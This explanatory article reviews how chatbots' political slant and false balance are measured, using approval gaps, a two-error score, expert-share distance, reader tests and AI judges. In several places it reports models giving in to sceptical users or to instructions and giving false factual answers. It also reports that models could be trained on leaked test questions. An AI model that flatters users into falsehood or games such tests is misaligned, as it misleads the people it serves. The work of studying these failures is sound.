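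Grok's default response resembles C in the worked example. The two sides approved of it almost equally, but both liked the balanced response more. Its average gap was small, but the gap varied widely by topic. Grok's answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and affirmative action and more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

Four of the five models' defaults leaned liberal, and GPT's leaned furthest, with a gap of 0.12. But on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most defaults got more approval from the conservative side.

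GPT-5.4 wrote both the most slanted default response and the balanced one, so its slant doesn't come from an inability to write balanced answers. The balanced version scored 0.08 higher than its default among conservatives and only 0.03 lower among liberals. This comparison somewhat favors the balanced version, because GPT-5.4 first drafted the full case for each side and then condensed both, while the default came from a single request for 150 words. But a developer could use the same two steps in a product.

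### What balance costs partisans

People gave the highest scores, about 0.75 on average, to responses that argued for their own side. Each side scored the balanced response about 0.06 lower, but agreement that it was fair fell by no more than 2 percent. Many partisans apparently enjoyed the one-sided response more but could tell that the balanced one was just as fair.

Some losses were much larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when they got the balanced response instead of one that agreed with them. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote that on school vouchers there are "not two sides of this coin".

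That is probably most of the explanation, but GPT-5.4 may also have weakened one side's case when it shortened the arguments, since approval fell sharply among the people best able to judge the case against abortion.

Participants strongly disliked only 4 percent of balanced responses, compared with 7 percent of defaults and 14 percent of one-sided responses. Among people who disliked a balanced response, 10 percent complained of false balance, and complaints about unclear writing were twice as common as with defaults. Balanced responses also had to fit two arguments, an introduction and a conclusion into 150 words.

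Charged questions made every kind of response harder to get right, especially default responses. Approval was significantly lower even for somewhat charged questions than for neutral ones. OpenAI found the same weakness with a completely different method. A test that uses only polite survey questions will make a model look better than it is, because people who are angry about immigration don't word their questions as neutrally as a pollster would.

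The participants were also rating answers to someone else's question. A person who has just typed an angry question may be less patient with the opposing case than a paid participant reading it in a survey. The sample was mostly female, with an average age of 40, and the researchers deliberately recruited slightly more conservatives than liberals. The political imbalance matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because they averaged each side's approval separately.

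Stray and colleagues hope that equal approval will also encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They haven't tested this, and people may forgive a misleading argument from their own side.

### When there are more than two sides

Most of these tests rely on the assumption that politics has a left and a right, which is only roughly true even in the United States. Stray and colleagues asked each participant about four issues, and most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were largely unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide, so the researchers defined the sides separately for each issue.

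Paired requests multiply quickly in a country with many parties, since two parties make one pair but eight make 28. With eight parties, a tester who compared every pair on 150 topics would need 4,200 comparisons for a single kind of task. The tester could instead make the same request once for each party, which takes only 1,200 replies, and compare each reply with the average. That would still show whether a model writes a worse speech for one party than for the others.

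Ratings of perceived slant are harder to adapt. An answer about nuclear power could look neutral between left and right and still ignore a green party that disagrees with both. If survey respondents were asked only which of two sides the answer favoured, their ratings would not show the omission.

Approval adapts better to more than two blocs. Suppose three blocs, listed from largest to smallest, give one response approval scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.30, and another 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The first response looks excellent if the tester asks only the two largest blocs. A tester who asks all three could choose the response with the highest minimum score, which is the second. On the American data, this rule gave almost the same results as choosing the response with the smallest gap.

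Someone still has to decide how many positions an answer should include. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number and guaranteeing a place to any like-minded group that is large enough. With four positions, a group would need a quarter of the population. A party with 10 percent support would be guaranteed a place only if the answer covered ten positions, which in a 150-word answer leaves 15 words for each. Naming every candidate in an election involves the same trade-off, and the same solution would work here.

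### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

Four of the tests included models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, though not the same versions.

| Test | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired requests, 2025 | 97% even-handed | 89% | 96% |
| Perceived slant, spring 2025 | Least slanted | Most slanted | Second most slanted |
| The Post's questions, 2026 | Both sides in 93% of cases | Most slanted | Leaned left more often than not |
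| Approval gap, 2026 | 0.07 towards liberals | 0.12 towards liberals | 0.01 towards liberals |

Gemini did better than GPT in all four tests. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single score, because the methods have different weaknesses. Grok ranks from nearly the best to nearly the worst, depending on the test.

The tests measured different things. Anthropic mostly measured how well a model helps people who have already taken a side, and Grok wrote for both sides willingly and almost never refused. The slant survey used direct questions on contested issues, and Grok often gave an opinion that people saw as left-wing. A model can help partisans on both sides fairly and still slant its own answers.

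GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are an even clearer example. They scored almost the same for even-handedness in the consistency-training study, which also used paired requests, but the Post put them at opposite ends of its ranking. A customer who wanted a model to draft speeches for any party could choose either, but on this evidence, one who wanted neutral answers for a school should prefer Gemini.

Similar methods can produce different results. Grok 4.3 scored only 53 percent in that study, while Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's test. xAI may have made the model less even-handed, but the studies also used different prompts and graders. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with Grok's own system prompt, which may have raised its score.

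Models that cover more viewpoints can also seem more slanted. On the questions and models that both studies shared, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and a slant score on which zero is neutral. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. One example of the pattern is o4-mini, which covered the most viewpoints on the political questions and ranked as the second most slanted model in the survey. An answer that includes several positions gives readers more to object to than a bland one that includes none.

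Coverage and approval can conflict too. Adding a sixth position to an answer on gun control cannot lower its coverage, but it can reduce approval by annoying people who hold the other five or by making the answer too long to read.

These differences let a company advertise whichever result suits it. In late 2025, xAI could truthfully have cited a score of 96 percent for even-handedness, even though the survey ranked Grok as the most left-leaning major model. A developer that wanted people to trust its results would choose its tests before seeing the scores, include people from each side among the judges, and publish the results for each issue as well as the average.

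## Measuring whether an answer makes unequal views look equal

A model that gives each side of every dispute an equally good paragraph would do very well on tests of even-handedness and equal approval. But it would also give the belief that vaccines cause autism as much room as the research that found no link. To catch this, a tester has to compare the model's answers with the evidence as well as with each other.

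### Scoring both errors at once

A tester could start with 100 settled questions and 100 contested ones. Let s be the share of settled questions that the model answers as settled, and correctly, and let c be the share of contested questions that it answers as contested. The score is

s + c − 1.

These illustrative results show how it works:

| Model | s | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances every answer | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
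| Takes a side every time | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually tells the two kinds apart | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Refuses every question | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Subtracting 1 gives a score of 0 to any model that treats every question the same way. Medical researchers use the same formula, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. A simple percentage of correct answers would be easier to inflate. On a test with 180 contested questions and 20 settled ones, a model that balances every answer would get 90 percent right but still score 0 here. Refusing to answer doesn't raise the score either, though it does on some tests of symmetry.

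A tester should publish s and c as well as the total. A score of 0.75 could come from a model that never commits false balance but treats a quarter of contested questions as settled, or from one that recognizes every contested question but gives false balance on a quarter of settled ones. These models need opposite corrections. Small differences between totals mean little, because with 100 questions of each kind, chance alone could move a score of 0.75 by about 0.09 either way.

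Mixed questions need one label for each claim. An answer about a carbon tax would count once towards s, for how it describes the cause of warming, and once towards c, for how it handles whether the tax is worth its cost.

Published audits tend to cover only one of the two errors. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit that checked health answers for false balance between science and non-science. The researchers rated 49.6 percent of 250 answers from five chatbots as problematic, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. But that category also included inaccurate and incomplete answers, so the figure doesn't show how common false balance was. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers also designed their prompts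 to push the chatbots towards bad advice and ran the test in February 2025. Developers have since replaced those models.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten provably false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. A model that confidently dismissed every disputed claim, including reasonable ones, would do very well on that test.

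In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 contested political, historical and religious questions, 50 times each. When the question asked directly for a yes or no, Mistral 7B stayed neutral on all 30, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 57 percent and Llama 3.3 70B on none. When the question instead made a statement and asked the model to confirm it with a yes or no, all five models stayed neutral on every question. Llama's c would therefore have been 0 with the first wording and 1 with the second.

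Arguments in the prompt mattered too. When the prompt included a paragraph of arguments for one side, gpt-oss-120b stayed neutral on only 23 percent of the direct yes-or-no questions. Cisneros-Velarde counted refusals as neutral, so a model could get a perfect result without explaining both sides. A two-error test should ask each question in several ways and check that neutral answers are useful.

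### Comparing an answer's shares with expert opinion

Counting answers as either settled or contested hides differences of degree. A finer measure compares the share of an answer that supports each view with the share of experts who hold it:

distance = ½ × the sum of |share of answer − share of experts| over all views.

It runs from 0, where the shares match, to 1, where they don't overlap at all. If 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and an answer gives each side half its words, the distance is

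½ × (|0.50 − 0.97| + |0.50 − 0.03|) = ½ × (0.47 + 0.47) = 0.47.

On the minimum-wage question in Koehler's experiment, 38 percent of economists agreed and 36 percent disagreed. If the tester counted only those who took a side, the same even split would score only about 0.01.

AI researchers already use measures of this kind, but *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) explains that they typically compare a model's answers with those of a surveyed population. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared the mix of topics in AI-written reviews with the mix in reviews by people. Such comparisons can show whether a model reflects what people think, but on a settled question, a model that matched public opinion would repeat the public's mistakes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that answers concentrated on one view can be appropriate when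 the reference group strongly agrees. For a question of fact, that group should be the relevant experts. The measure doesn't apply to abortion, which has no equivalent group because a poll of doctors or philosophers can't settle it.

Even on settled questions, counting words can mislead. A 100-word answer on climate change might devote 20 words to the scientific conclusion, 15 to the claim that natural cycles explain the warming, and 65 to why that claim is wrong. A program that sorted sentences by the view they discuss would assign 80 words to the dissenters and report a distance of 0.77. Sorting sentences by the view they support would assign the dissenters 15 words and give a distance of 0.12. The second method is better, but it requires a judge who understands the argument.

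An answer can also match the experts' shares exactly and still be poor. It could spend 97 words on the evidence for human-caused warming and end with "some scientists disagree". The distance would be 0, but the reader wouldn't learn how few scientists disagree, or why the rest think those few are wrong.

Experiments with readers also suggest that word counts are the wrong thing to measure. In the televised vaccine debates that Schmid and colleagues staged, answering the opponent's claims reliably helped, but outnumbering the opponent did not. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports that corrections of health misinformation work modestly better when they deal with both sides. A good rebuttal has to describe the mistaken claim, which gives that claim more words. Share distance is therefore most useful as a quick way to find answers that someone should read, such as those that give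 each side of a 97-to-3 question equal space.

### Asking readers what they concluded

False balance does its harm in the reader's mind, so the most direct test is to ask readers. A tester would randomly assign people to read different answers and then ask how many of 100 experts they think agree with the claim. The error is

perceived agreement − true agreement.

A reader test needs a comparison group to separate the effect of the model's answer from what people already believed. In the climate experiment by Cook and colleagues, the error was −33.5 points among people who read the balanced article, but already −28.1 among people who read no article.

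The same method can detect an answer that makes a contested question of fact look settled. If readers of an answer concluded that 80 percent of economists agreed with a claim about the minimum wage, when only 38 percent did, the error would be +42 points. Questions of value have no true percentage, but the tester could ask readers whether they think informed people still disagree.

Readers don't always interpret an answer the way its author or a grader does. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap between the position an AI took and the position participants thought it had taken. In 21 percent of cases, participants switched to the AI's side after reading its answer. A grader could correctly label an answer "clearly for the consensus" and still misjudge its effect on readers.

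When Stray and colleagues asked people why they disliked an answer, the reasons included false balance and overconfidence about contested claims. But such complaints are a weaker guide than readers' estimates, because someone who is sure of a view may see false balance in any answer that mentions the other side.

Cost is the main problem. Estimates in the climate experiment varied so much between people that a tester would need about 300 readers in each group to reliably detect a 5-point difference. Repeating that for 100 questions and several models would be very expensive. A developer could instead test a small sample of answers on readers and use the results to check whether a cheaper automated score predicts what people conclude.

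### Three small models and a sceptical user

A model that states the consensus when asked neutrally might still back away from it once the user expresses doubt. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, three models that anyone can download. Each has about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.

Cheon collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about established facts, and others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon wrote five versions of each and varied the user's attitude between neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical. The concerned user served as a check, because a model that reacted as much to concern as to doubt was probably responding to any sign of emotion.

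An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for how faithfully it stated the consensus. A program also counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented the issue as two-sided.

None of the models resorted to false balance on climate change. The judge's scores stayed near the minimum for false balance and near the maximum for fidelity. The phrase counts changed more. In response to strong scepticism, Llama used almost three times as much consensus language, rising from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's measure, while its hedging and two-sided phrases stayed flat. Qwen's consensus language rose by 0.054 and its tone softened, while Mistral's consensus language barely changed. Expressions of concern had almost no effect on any of the models.

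In a phrase count, a change of style can look like a change of position. Cheon therefore had a judge compare Llama's answers to neutral and strongly sceptical users on the same item. The judge picked the answer to the sceptic as firmer in 63.6 percent of pairs.

Llama was less dependable on vaccines than on climate. When a strongly sceptical user repeated a myth, Llama's use of consensus language fell by 0.050 for vaccine myths but rose by 0.133 for climate myths. Qwen behaved much the same on vaccine facts as on climate facts, so the weakness isn't common to all small models. The fall only shows that Llama used certain phrases less often, and it may still have rejected the myth. Even so, a slightly weaker rebuttal is worrying when the user is a parent hesitant about vaccines.

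Longer conversations revealed more problems. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, the last openly conspiratorial, Qwen's assertiveness score fell by 0.22. Llama's average fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but it became less firm about established facts (down 0.38) while arguing harder against myths (up 0.50). Mistral became more assertive. Cheon used few items per condition for this part, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

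Cheon also tried to explain why the models differed, by training a simple classifier to detect whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical from a model's internal activity. The classifier was always right for Llama and Qwen but only 72 percent right for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism. That is plausible, but the reported margins of error imply only about 50 examples per model, and an experiment that directly altered Llama's internal activity was inconclusive.

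This is good evidence that user scepticism doesn't automatically produce false balance, at least on famous scientific questions. It isn't evidence about premature closure, because Cheon analysed value-laden questions separately and left them out of the main results. Cheon also didn't ask readers what they concluded, so it is unclear whether a shift of 0.05 in consensus language would affect their beliefs.

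### What larger models do

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are much smaller than the ones most people use, and companies add search, memory and system prompts to their products. We can therefore infer little about the error rate in Claude or ChatGPT from the rate in a small model. Small models are better for finding out what can go wrong, since researchers can run them thousands of times and examine their internal workings. Based on Cheon's results, testers of larger models have good reason to cover several sciences and several conversation turns.

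The limited evidence on how larger models handle climate change is fairly reassuring. Five of the six models that Timoneda tested in 2026 kept to the scientific consensus whatever the user's politics. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on ten topics. Some prompts stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question. Others also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief.

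A user's stated belief alone made little difference. Depending on the topic, models sided with the user in 43 to 57 percent of answers, where 50 percent would mean no effect. On climate change they did so in 54 percent, which was barely statistically significant. Instructions had much more influence, even on facts. Half the climate change prompts pushed towards the truth and half away from it, so a model that always gave the true answer would follow the instruction half the time. The models followed it 62.7 percent of the time, so they must have given the false answer to at least a quarter of the prompts that pushed towards it.

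Users may legitimately ask for one side's evidence, but these users then asked a factual question, which a model should answer truthfully. The result is closer to giving in to the user than to false balance, which the format discouraged because it required a yes or no. In every condition, at most 11 percent of answers were balanced.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) comes closer to a two-error test because it included both debatable and settled claims. It compared the final opinion of simulated groups of AI agents with their average starting opinion. On debatable claims, each of the four models' groups ended near their starting average. On vaccines and the flat Earth, groups run by Claude and GPT-5.5 moved away from the average because of the models' own knowledge. DeepSeek's groups did so only on the flat Earth, and Gemini's ended near the average on every claim.

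That pull is a flaw in a simulation of public opinion, but users need it in a factual answer. Gemini's agents were playing people with assigned opinions, so its result doesn't show that it would tell a user the Earth might be flat. The result does show that models that behave identically on contested questions can differ on settled ones, and a test of balance alone would miss that difference.

Easy, settled questions can also hide differences between models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. All rated a basic fact about evolution high and a refuted theory of inheritance near zero. The third statement started from real ideas in evolutionary biology and drew an unsupported conclusion about ethnic groups and migration. In November 2025, the default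 fast versions of Grok rated it 70 to 75. Models from other companies rated it between 15 and 45, and a 45 comes close to presenting a rejected claim as equally likely to be true or false.

Every model would have scored full marks on the two easy statements alone. Misleading claims often begin with something true, so the half of a test that covers settled questions needs statements like the third.

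A test on a fresh account can miss false balance caused by stored information about the user. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models fixed search results and asked about the 2026 midterm elections. Adding a stored note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. The questions weren't about settled science, but a similar note could plausibly affect which vaccine sources a parent sees. Testers should therefore repeat some questions on an account with a stored note that the user is sceptical.

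### Who decides which questions are settled

All these measures depend on correctly labelled questions, and researchers sometimes mislabel them. Adas and colleagues listed the human cause of climate change as an "opinion-based" topic, along with abortion. They were studying how users influence models, so the label did little harm, but in a two-error test the same label would penalise accurate models.

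Suppose ten of the 100 questions labelled contested are actually settled. A model that answers every question correctly would get 1.00 for s and 0.90 for c, giving an overall score of 0.90. A model that gives false balance on those ten questions and answers the rest correctly would score 1.00, so the test would reward false balance.

Questions also need precise wording to be labeled correctly. Scarso and colleagues chose Lamarckism, the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, as their refuted theory. Because newer research has partly revived some versions of it, they tested a strong version that biologists still reject. "Is Lamarckism false?" would have been too broad a question for the settled half.

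Agreement among AI models shouldn't determine the labels. Triedman and Shmatikov asked models to take sides on debate topics and found 21 on which nearly all their answers backed the same side. This shows that the models have similar leanings, not that the debates are settled. AI models may also be reluctant to call anything contested. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes AI judges that saw evidence for and against a claim and picked a side, even though their instructions let them answer that the evidence conflicted.

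Expert panels are a better source of labels. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI had senior experts write standards for neutral answers about the news. The standards cover, among other faults, false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence. When two other experts applied the standards separately, their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable, but even trained experts often disagreed about whether an answer was neutral.

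Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might choose different labels, and that forcing one label on every answer hides uncertainty. In a two-error test, two independent panels could label every question and publish their reasons. If a model's score differed a lot between the panels, the labels would be too uncertain to support a ranking. The tester could also put questions such as the origin of COVID-19 in a third group, where a good answer says which way the evidence leans without calling the question settled.

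### Judges that make the same mistakes

Testing thousands of answers usually requires an AI judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared judges from Google and OpenAI on paired political requests. The researchers checked 12 of the judges' disagreements by hand and agreed with Google's Gemini on 11. OpenAI's model had treated a pair as equal when both replies contained plenty of text, even if one rebutted the arguments the user had asked for. A judge like that would also miss false balance, because it would check only for two full paragraphs.

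Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With n judges and an average correlation r, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The most accurate frontier models shared even more of their errors, including models from different companies. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) chose judges partly for their different political leanings. That is a sensible precaution on contested topics, but such judges could still share a mistaken belief about what experts think.

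Training a judge on expert decisions seems more promising. Forum AI's judge agreed with the experts' verdict on neutrality for about 86 percent of answers. In a separate comparison on spotting bad sources, the judge built on the experts' standards did far better than AI agents that had written their own.

An error rate of 14 percent would still distort the two-error score. If a judge misreads a share e of answers, equally often for settled and contested questions, then

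measured score = true score × (1 − 2e).

With e at 0.14, a model whose true score is 0.75 would score only 0.54. The ranking of models would stay the same if the judge misread all of them equally often, but it could reverse if the judge favored its own company's style. The tester could estimate e for each model by having people check a few hundred answers.

Forum AI's published results don't separate false balance from other failures. In May 2026 it reported that four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. Because the 90 percent figure combines all three kinds of failure, a developer couldn't tell from it whether its model should take more positions or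 fewer.

### Labels that age and tests that leak

A label that seems well supported can turn out to be wrong. A tester who relied on the World Health Organization's 2021 report on the origin of COVID-19 might have marked down models that rightly called the question open. Testers should record the date and evidence for every label and review it when important new research appears.

Test results also go out of date, sometimes within days. Scarso and colleagues found that the ratings Grok 4 gave the pseudo-scientific statement on its website ranged from 10 to 92 in late October and early November 2025. About a week later they had settled between 70 and 75, with no announced change of version. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the statement an average of 75 through the API that developers use and 5.5 on the website, where most of its answers were 0. Testers should therefore report the date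 and product with each score, and test the version that ordinary people see.

Publishing the questions also lets developers train their models on them. A model might learn to call the listed vaccine myths false without getting any better at judging an unfamiliar claim. Forum AI keeps its questions secret for this reason. It also aims to replace 35 percent of them each round. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mislabelled questions, and vendors had reason to object when the General Services Administration proposed to test their models by undisclosed methods. A reasonable compromise would be for testers to publish each question after retiring it, along with its label and the reasons for that label.

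Testers can also pair a settled question with a contested one on the same subject, which makes the test harder to pass by rote. For example, they could ask whether human emissions are warming the planet and whether a carbon tax is worth its cost, or whether vaccines cause autism and whether schools should require vaccination. A model that had only learned to sound certain about climate change and vaccines would get the first question in each pair right but wrongly treat the second as settled.
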